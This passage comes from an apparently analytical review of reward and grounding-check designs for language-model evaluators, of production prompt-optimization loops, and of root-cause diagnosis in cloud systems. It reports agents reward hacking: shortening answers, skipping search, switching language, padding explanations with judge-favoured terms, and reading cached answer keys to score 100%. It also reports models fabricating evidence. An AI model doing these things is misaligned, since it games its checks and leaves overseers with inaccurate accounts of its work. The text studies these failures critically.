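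One checker, Meditron-3-8B, chose its verdicts by comparing the probabilities it gave to the possible labels, and it marked 97 to 99% of claims neutral. That makes $\phi$ close to zero for nearly every answer. GRPO learns only from differences in reward between answers, and the check then adds almost nothing to those differences. Ji and colleagues call this signal collapse. A distilled version of the same model had reached 81.2% accuracy on a fixed test, so such a test would have given little warning of the problem.

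They traced the collapse to several causes. The system had cut the retrieved evidence to 256 tokens, which left one or two sentences per passage. Allowing 768 tokens raised the share of claims marked supported from 0 to 35.7%. Splitting the answers into smaller claims raised it only to 37.5%, and using GPT-4o-mini for the verdicts brought it to between 66 and 78%. Much of the problem therefore came from how little evidence the checker received. A checker that receives a truncated log could fail in the same way.

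The comparison between the working checkers supports a weaker conclusion than the one drawn from it. BERTScore measures how close an answer is in meaning to a doctor's reference answer, and F1 measures the word overlap between the two.

| Checker in the reward | Claims marked supported | BERTScore | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meditron-3-8B, collapsed | 0% | 0.599 | 0.197 |
| Small classifier trained on clinical notes | 54.0% | 0.600 | 0.215 |
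| GPT-4o-mini | 86.1% | 0.591 | 0.184 |

The model trained with the checker that marked 86.1% of claims supported was slightly worse. But each row is a single run, and Ji and colleagues accept that a difference of 0.009 in BERTScore could be noise. Their other runs suggest this too, since setting the check's weight to zero should have nearly the same effect as a collapsed checker, yet those two set-ups scored 0.576 and 0.605. The support rates are also hard to compare, because the paper describes them in one place as the classifier's own verdicts and in another as GPT-4o-mini's.

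The changes in behaviour are much larger and more convincing. With GPT-4o-mini as the checker, each repair led to a new shortcut:

| Change to the set-up | What the agent then did |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini as checker | Cut its answers from 394 to 130 characters on average |
| Penalty for very short answers | Wrote 216 characters, but skipped the search 98% of the time |
| Bonus of 0.1 for searching | Searched 96.6% of the time, but went back to 141 characters |
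| Limits on searches and turns | Wrote 64.4% of its answers in Chinese |
| Instruction to answer in English | Stopped writing in Chinese |

After all these repairs the agent had a BERTScore of 0.601, the same as with the small classifier and no repairs of this kind.

Ji and colleagues blame the strength of the signal, but the base reward probably contributed. It weights exact match with the reference at 58%, F1 at 25% and length at 17%, with full marks for length at 80 characters. Long free-text answers almost never match a reference exactly, so an answer with a typical F1 of 0.2 has a base reward of about 0.22, three quarters of it for length. The grounding multiplier leaves that reward unchanged if the checker finds all the answer's claims neutral. An answer that shares no words with the reference but has 80 characters of well-supported text gets 0.17, which the multiplier doubles to 0.33.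 The multiplier was meant to stop grounding from compensating for a wrong answer, but it fails to do so with these weights.

A high rate of support does not by itself cause the shortcuts. With Qwen3-4B as the agent, the small classifier marked 85.3% of claims as supported, and none of the shortcuts took over. Ji and colleagues conclude that the signal depends on the agent and the checker together, so a checker has to be tested on the texts the model writes during training. Someone evaluating training runs can easily monitor the share of groups in which the check gives every diagnosis the same score.

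### Zero tolerance or an error rate

Designers also have to choose how to combine the verdicts on individual claims. *MARCH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests two ways, using one model in three roles. The Solver answers a question from documents, and the Proposer turns the claims in that answer, mainly the numerical ones, into question-answer pairs. The Checker then answers the Proposer's questions from the documents without seeing the Solver's text. For diagnosis A, "Success rose to 0.40", the Proposer would ask for the success rate in the second half of the run. The claimed 0.40 can't influence the Checker, so if it reads 0.04 in the log, the mismatch exposes the error.

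The error-rate reward is proportional to the number of mismatches, and the zero-tolerance reward treats one mismatch like ten:

$$R_{\text{ERR}} = -\frac{N_{\text{err}}}{N_{\text{total}}}, \qquad R_{\text{ZTR}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if every claim matches} \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The first is the share of correct claims minus 1. GRPO subtracts the group's average, so the minus 1 would cancel out, leaving the same reward that Pham and colleagues' models exploited, applied to claims instead of sentences.

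The zero-tolerance reward depends strongly on the answer's length. If each claim is right with probability $p$, independently of the others, the expected reward for an answer with $k$ claims is $p^k - 1$.

| Claims in the answer | Error rate, $p = 0.95$ | Zero tolerance, $p = 0.95$ | Zero tolerance, $p = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.50 |
| 5 | −0.05 | −0.23 | −0.97 |
| 10 | −0.05 | −0.40 | −1.00 |

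Under zero tolerance, each additional claim raises the risk of failing, even for a model whose claims are usually grounded, so the model has an incentive to make fewer claims. A model whose claims are often ungrounded almost always receives −1. At TimeOmni-1's rate of 49.4% grounded claims, with ten claims per diagnosis, fewer than one in a hundred groups of eight diagnoses would contain one that passes. The training signal would then collapse as it did with the medical checker, even if the grounding checker made no errors.

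Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with both rewards, using PPO, an older method that compares each reward with a second network's prediction instead of a group average. Zero tolerance did better overall, averaging 61.25 against 55.46 when they trained the Solver and the Checker together. The next table splits the averages into four grounding tests and three sets of questions that require facts from several documents.

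| Roles trained | Reward | Grounding tests | Multi-document questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solver | Error rate | 69.0 | 29.1 |
| Solver | Zero tolerance | 79.5 | 31.6 |
| Solver and Checker | Error rate | 75.8 | 28.3 |
| Solver and Checker | Zero tolerance | 78.8 | 37.8 |

Zero tolerance led in every comparison, but its lead on the grounding tests shrank from 10.5 points to 3 when the Checker was trained too. The better scores on questions with definite answers are evidence that the model hadn't simply stopped making claims. All the figures are probably somewhat too high, because Li and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 20 steps and reported the one with the best average on these same tests.

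Li and colleagues also compared penalties with bonuses. Scoring success as 0 and failure as −1 gave an average of 59.06, while scoring them as 1 and 0 gave 50.42. The two scales differ only by a constant, which GRPO would subtract, so the switch should not benefit a system that uses GRPO. With PPO, the constant can matter while the second network is still learning to predict rewards. They suggest that successes are too rare at first for bonuses to provide much contrast.

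Under the current formula, an answer with no checkable claims gets the best possible score, because nothing in it can fail to match. Training the Solver and the Checker on the same reward is another weakness, because it rewards them for agreeing. If both learned to read the shaped-reward column as success, diagnosis B would get full marks. Li and colleagues recognise that the reward could be hacked and propose a first remedy. For a numerical log, the simplest protection is to have a program look up the answers, since training cannot change how the program reads a cell.

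### References that must appear in the search log

Su, Guo and colleagues (2026, *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate*) trained Qwen3-30B-A3B to write peer reviews of scientific papers using a search tool. To check grounding, a program compares the title and identifier of every reference in the review with the records the tool returned. If any reference is missing from those records, the whole review gets a penalty of −1.

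That penalty is part of a longer sum:

$$r_{\text{total}} = r_{\text{polar}} + r_{\text{format}} + r_{\text{tool}} + r_{\text{cite}}$$

The first term, from −2 to 2, measures how similar the review is to a human-written review of the same paper. The others prevent most of the shortcuts described above. A review loses points if it is shorter than 2,000 characters or longer than 10,000, if it lacks a required section, or if the agent never searched. It normally has to cite between two and five papers, which prevents the model from satisfying the check by citing nothing. It also loses points for repeating citations too often.

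Training raised the average score for grounded references from −0.817 to 0.856. If a clean review scores +1, as the published figures imply, the share of clean reviews rose from about 9% to about 93%. The model was trained on this measure, so a large rise was to be expected. Similarity to human reviews also rose, from 0.79 to 0.90, on a second measure that was not part of the reward, which is better evidence that the reviews improved.

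On the same scale, GPT-5.2 scored −0.463 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored −0.783. The program counts a reference as ungrounded whenever the search didn't return it, even if the paper exists and the model remembered it correctly, so these scores don't mean that the two models invented most of their references. GPT-5.2's low score for tool use suggests that it often searched too little or too much. Such a strict rule is an advantage when checking a diagnosis, because the text should include only values that are in the log.

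The check confirms only that the reference exists. A review can cite a real paper from the search results and misreport its findings, just as diagnosis B cites a real 0.81 and calls it success. Su and colleagues' only other protection against this is the similarity term, which gives only a rough measure of the whole review.

### Paying for a useful conclusion

Some of these designs are harder than others to satisfy with worthless text. Rewarding the share of claims that are supported does nothing to prevent such text. Zero tolerance for unsupported claims discourages errors more strongly, but it also encourages shorter text. Requiring a minimum amount of content, as in the peer reviews, prevents silence and one-line answers. Requiring certain values, such as the success rate, would prevent the omission in diagnosis C. However, the text that only recites four values meets all of these conditions.

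To do better than the recital, the reward has to depend on what the diagnosis is good for. One possibility, which none of these studies tried, is to multiply grounding by usefulness:

$$R = G \cdot \max(0,\; U - U_0)$$

$G$ is the share of grounded claims, or 0 if the diagnosis has none. $U$ is the learner's success rate after a model has acted on the diagnosis, and $U_0$ is its success rate when the same model acts on the bare measurements. A diagnosis that only restates the measurements adds nothing to them, so its expected reward is low. A false statement that happens to help, like the rule against answering "unknown" in Melcer and colleagues' prompt, also earns little, because $G$ is low. Without the maximum, a harmful diagnosis could score higher by being false, because a smaller $G$ would bring the negative product closer to zero.

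Most of the computation would go into measuring $U$. With eight diagnoses per group and a probe of 500 episodes for each, as in Wang and colleagues' experiments, one log would require 4,000 episodes of training before the evaluator received one update. The result would also be noisy, since success rates in those experiments varied widely between runs. The maximum turns some of that noise into reward, because a useless diagnosis scores above zero if its probe is lucky but isn't penalized if its probe is unlucky. Averaging several probes per diagnosis would reduce the noise but require several times as many episodes.

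## Failure reports from production and from real system telemetry

Loops that act on written diagnoses already run in production. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of running them on prompts for contract analysis, legal compliance review and code-quality ratings. In the current version, a model called the Critic reads the cases a prompt failed and writes a diagnosis. A second model drafts a change to the prompt, and a third, the Teacher, grades the draft. A coordinating agent then applies the change and reruns the test cases. Several of the failures below come from earlier versions with fewer safeguards.

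### Wrong judgements in a production loop

Wahi counts eleven ways the evaluation failed, although the catalogue lists twelve. One began with a bug in the program that turned human reviewers' comments into labels. If a particular string was missing, the program marked the clause as compliant, even when the reviewer had written that it broke the rules. The agent correctly flagged that one agreement lacked mandatory tax clauses, but the judge scored the flag as an error because the label was wrong. The loop then diagnosed the flag as the fault and deleted the tax rules from the prompt.

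Both the judge and the diagnosis agreed with the recorded label, so a grounding check would have passed them, since it relies on the log being correct. Catching this error would have required checking the reviewer's original comment.

A log can also contain values that nobody measured. A separate loop rewrote the code-quality judge's prompt to bring its ratings closer to human ratings. In an early prototype, the loop replaced the judge's rubric with a placeholder. The judge then wrote text without any ratings, and the program that read its output filled in 3 out of 5 for every quality. Because the human ratings were often near 3, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 points, and the loop adopted the broken prompt. Recording the ratings as missing would have prevented this. The false alarms on the simulated walking tasks had a similar cause.

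In other cases, the judge relied on real evidence but misinterpreted it. It rated a service 4 out of 5 for robustness even though the service kept allocating memory and never released it. A human expert rated it 1. In another case, a library silently discarded every error, and the judge praised this as defensive. A citation to that code would have been correct, but the judge drew the wrong conclusion from it, as in diagnosis C.

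The order of the judge's output may also matter. Wahi argues that a judge that must score first will make up reasons to fit the score. Asking for the reasons first, with the same rubric, raised exact agreement with the reference scores from 23 to 28 of the 54 code repositories (42.6% to 51.9%). The original prompt had already matched 25, so the improvement could be luck. Human experts supplied the reference scores for only 15 of the repositories, and a model tuned to match those experts supplied the other 39. The test measured only the scores, so it doesn't show whether the reasons became more accurate.

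In one compliance suite, the loop changed the prompt so that every explanation opened with a preamble full of terms the judge rewarded. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent was no better at finding defects.

### Fixed rules with the last word

Wahi's remedy is to let fixed rules overrule the models. The coordinating agent rejects a change before the Teacher sees it if the change:

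- adds more than one example
- makes more than two edits, or five if the Critic has called for restructuring
- tells the agent to read files, browse or run commands
- leaves a prompt that the software can't parse, or alters the required output format.

The Teacher cannot reverse a rejection. If a change passes both stages, the loop applies it and keeps it only if

$$R(S \oplus p) \ge R(S)$$

where $S$ is the current prompt, $S \oplus p$ is the prompt with change $p$, and $R$ is the share of training cases that the agent passes.

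These safeguards intervened 13 times in about 50 rounds. Six interventions reversed changes that the Teacher had approved and that then lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. This is good evidence that a model's approval of a text is a poor predictor of the text's effect. The total of 13 is less reliable because it includes the placeholder incident, although Wahi writes elsewhere that the loop adopted that prompt and only a human audit caught it.

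Another intervention followed from a canary, a test case that no agent can pass by answering honestly. The original canary was accidental. Its answer key required the agent to report an ordinary full stop as a fatal violation. Some agents passed it because they had found the answer keys in cached files. Their reported score was 100%, but it fell to 68.1% once they had no access to files.

None of the fixed rules checks whether the Critic's diagnosis is true. Running the cases again would not have saved the tax rules either, because the second run would have used the same wrong labels. A grounding check on the diagnosis would add little to total token use. In the one run with full records, the three models used about 15,000 tokens to diagnose, draft and grade a change, while running the test cases used about 45 million.

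Wahi also proposes a judge made up of four models, but has not tested it. The first would list the facts about a piece of code without scoring it. Two others would use that list to argue for a high and a low score, and the fourth would check the critical findings against the list before deciding. A confirmed memory leak would limit the robustness score to 2, however persuasive the case for a higher score. This could correct the leniency described above, but no step checks the list itself against the code.

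A single practitioner's report can establish that these failures happen in working systems but not how common they are, and Wahi warns against inferring frequencies from the catalogue. All the models came from one family, most of the test suites had fewer than 20 cases, and outsiders cannot rerun the private systems. No parallel loop ran without the safeguards, so the number of interventions doesn't show how much harm they prevented.

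### Invented and misread evidence in cloud systems

Root cause analysis of cloud systems is closer to diagnosing a training run than work on contracts or code is, because it also involves describing measurements. A model reads a failing system's telemetry and names the fault. The telemetry includes metrics (such as memory use), event logs (text messages from the software) and traces (records of how requests pass between services).

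Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026), in *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, tested six open-weight models on 300 fault cases from two cloud applications. A program first converted the telemetry into alerts, such as an "up" alert when a metric rose more than three standard deviations above its mean. The models then gave three ranked explanations, each with a component, a fault type and a justification. They worked either in a single pass or by looking up components with tools, for a total of 48,000 runs. The best model's top-ranked explanation had the right component and fault type in 31% of cases on one application and 3.5% on the other.

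GPT-5 then searched 3,073 of the reasoning records for 16 kinds of failure. Four of them concern invented or misread evidence:

| Failure | What the model does | How common it was |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated evidence | Cites an alert, metric, event-log entry or trace that is not in the input | Belongs to the group with the highest average frequency |
| Metric misread | Takes a fall in memory use as a sign of high memory use | Similar across most models |
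| Simulated tool output | Assumes what a tool would return and treats it as fact | Varied widely between models and ways of working |
| Arithmetic error | Reports a rise of 200% when it was 20% | Rare throughout |

The first row groups fabrication with weak evidence, events in the wrong order and unsupported causal links, so a high average for the four does not show that fabrication alone was common. Metric misreadings may be undercounted, since GPT-5 had instructions to stop checking an explanation once it found fabricated evidence in it. Arithmetic errors were probably rare in part because alerts marked "up" or "down" leave little to calculate. On average, a record contained about five kinds of failure.

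The failures most clearly linked to wrong answers were settling on one explanation too early, repeating earlier steps, choosing evidence arbitrarily and keeping a claim after contrary evidence appeared. When one of these was present, accuracy was at least 15 percentage points lower. Fabricated evidence was not among them, but that doesn't show it is harmless. Riddell and colleagues counted a run as correct if any of its three explanations was right, and as containing a failure if any of the three had it, so a fabricated alert and the right answer could come from different explanations in the same run.

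Removing the trace alerts raised the share of fully correct explanations by up to 7 points, apparently because there were so many that they distracted the models from rarer signals. Removing the metrics, however, typically made the models 7 to 15 points worse at finding the faulty component. An evaluator of training runs might similarly do better with a selected log than with everything recorded during the run.

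### Working back from the known cause

A wrong diagnosis can mean that the model reasoned badly or that the telemetry did not contain the answer. *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (Gopal and Krishnan, 2026) separates the two with an audit that starts from the right answer. It uses OpenRCA, a benchmark of real telemetry from three enterprise systems. Each case covers 30 minutes of telemetry, which can amount to about 2 gigabytes. The model has to identify the faulty component, the time the fault began, the reason for the fault, or some combination of these.

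A program reduced each case to the measurements that crossed fixed thresholds, and a model made its diagnosis from those. A second model then audited the errors. It received the known cause, the first model's reasoning and all the unusual measurements for the component at fault, and it could consult the event logs and traces. From these it tried to build a chain of evidence leading to the known cause. The audit classed an error as a reasoning gap if the second model found the evidence, and as data ambiguity if no source contained the necessary signal. It classed errors about the component, the reason and the time separately, and its labels agreed with those of two engineers who maintain such systems.

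In the running example, diagnosis C would be a reasoning gap, because it contradicts the log. A wrong answer about the effect of the last edit would be data ambiguity, because the log does not contain enough information to determine that effect. Better instructions or training could close a reasoning gap. The remedy for data ambiguity is to record more, because rewarding an evaluator for naming a cause that cannot be determined from its log would teach it to guess.

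Hindsight biases the audit towards finding reasoning gaps. A model that has been given the answer can often build a plausible chain of reasoning to it, even if the evidence also supports several other causes. Gopal and Krishnan therefore treat their count of ambiguous cases as a minimum.

They also turned the audits into rules for later diagnoses. Each rule had to cite a specific measurement or finding from an audit, and the system discarded any that didn't. The rules came from one deployment of an online shop, and the test used a second deployment with the same layout and types of fault.

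| Rules in the model's prompt | Cases solved |
|---|---|
| None | 14.1% |
| Written by a model from the names of the faults and metrics | 19.2% |
| Written by hand with a coding assistant | 24.4% |
| Drawn from the audits | 35.9% |

Using the audit rules led to 17 more solved cases than using no rules, and the difference remained significant after correction for multiple tests. This is direct evidence that diagnoses of past failures can improve later work. The comparison doesn't show what the citation requirement contributed, because every version with audit rules included it. The audits also depended on known causes, and the cause is seldom known when a live system fails.

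### Extracting the evidence first

Both of these studies had a program find the unusual measurements before the model began to reason. *EviRCA*, by Wang, Qin and colleagues (2026), is a complete diagnostic system that divides the work in the same way. Its program compares each metric with its normal range for the day and looks for slow or failed requests and bursts of event-log messages. It records what it finds on evidence cards, each of which lists a component, a type of resource, the time the anomaly began, the supporting metrics and some possible reasons. The model reads the cards and can look up details with fixed tools, but it cannot run code on the raw telemetry.

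In one example, the program produced six cards for a half-hour failure in a telecom system. Two database services had brief connection spikes at about 04:01 to 04:03, but users were not affected until 04:19, so the model ruled them out. One container, an isolated unit of running software, was responding 3.9 times more slowly than normal, and its processor use had been very high since 04:19. The machine it ran on was also busy, but a neighbouring container there was healthy. The model correctly identified the slow container as the cause.

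The next table gives the percentage of OpenRCA cases in which DeepSeek-V4-Pro got every requested answer right. RCA-Agent writes code and runs it on the raw telemetry. Oracle Sampling answers in one step from a sample of metrics that engineers chose as informative.

| Method | Bank | Telecom | Market | All 335 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RCA-Agent | 17.6 | 11.8 | 9.5 | 13.1 |
| Oracle Sampling | 12.5 | 19.6 | 14.9 | 14.6 |
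| EviRCA | 52.2 | 62.7 | 29.7 | 43.9 |

With a second model, Qwen3.7-Plus, EviRCA solved 40.6% of the cases, while the other two each solved at most 15.2%. EviRCA also used 15 to 26 times fewer tokens than RCA-Agent.

Stronger baselines exist. Gopal and Krishnan cite published results for RCAFlow, which follows workflows built from troubleshooting documents and generates new analysis code for each case. It had a case-weighted average of about 39% across the three systems, and on Market it did better than EviRCA, at 34.5%. The comparison is rough because RCAFlow used an older DeepSeek model. Still, RCAFlow came fairly close to EviRCA overall even though it analyses telemetry as it goes, and without its knowledge base it solved only 10 to 16% of cases. Knowledge of the system may therefore matter as much as the separation.

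EviRCA's ablation removes one part at a time but keeps the separation in every version, so it does not show how much the separation contributes. Removing the trace evidence lowered the Telecom score by 45.1 points, and removing the step that links slow containers to the machine they share lowered it by 37.3. On Bank and Market, no removal changed the score by as much as 4 points. Isolating the effect of the separation would require giving the same cards to a model that can also run code on the raw telemetry.

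Wang, Qin and colleagues overstate their case when they write that the model can no longer invent data points because it never sees the raw series. One of its tools returns a shortened version of a series, and the model could still misquote a card in its explanation. The time in the final answer is safer because the program copies it from the card, much as it would fill a placeholder in a program-checked citation. The scores cover only the final answers, so they do not measure how often the explanations misstate the evidence.

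Most of the remaining errors were errors of judgement. The true component was missing from the cards in 22.5% of failed cases with a single fault. In 35%, the model blamed another component that the fault had affected more visibly. In 21% it chose the wrong reason, and in 14% it traced the fault along the wrong path. Some of these cases may have been ambiguous, since both models failed 81 to 87% of the cases that either one failed.

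Separation also leaves the model with little chance of finding what the program missed, because the model can't search the raw telemetry. In 89.6% of EviRCA's failures on network faults in Market, the true component was missing from the cards. A fixed summary of a training run would have the same weakness if it left out the metric that explained the failure.

All three telemetry studies measure whether a model names the right cause. None changes the cloud system in response and measures whether it then works better, so they provide no direct evidence about later learning by that system. The audit rules improved the model's own diagnoses. Gopal and Krishnan also mention OpsAgent, whose diagnostic agents train on 60% of the benchmark's labelled cases. Wahi's loop does update itself in production, using diagnoses of documents and code. If a similar loop for telemetry made the most common error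 in EviRCA's results, it would repair a component that was only showing symptoms, and the fault would remain.
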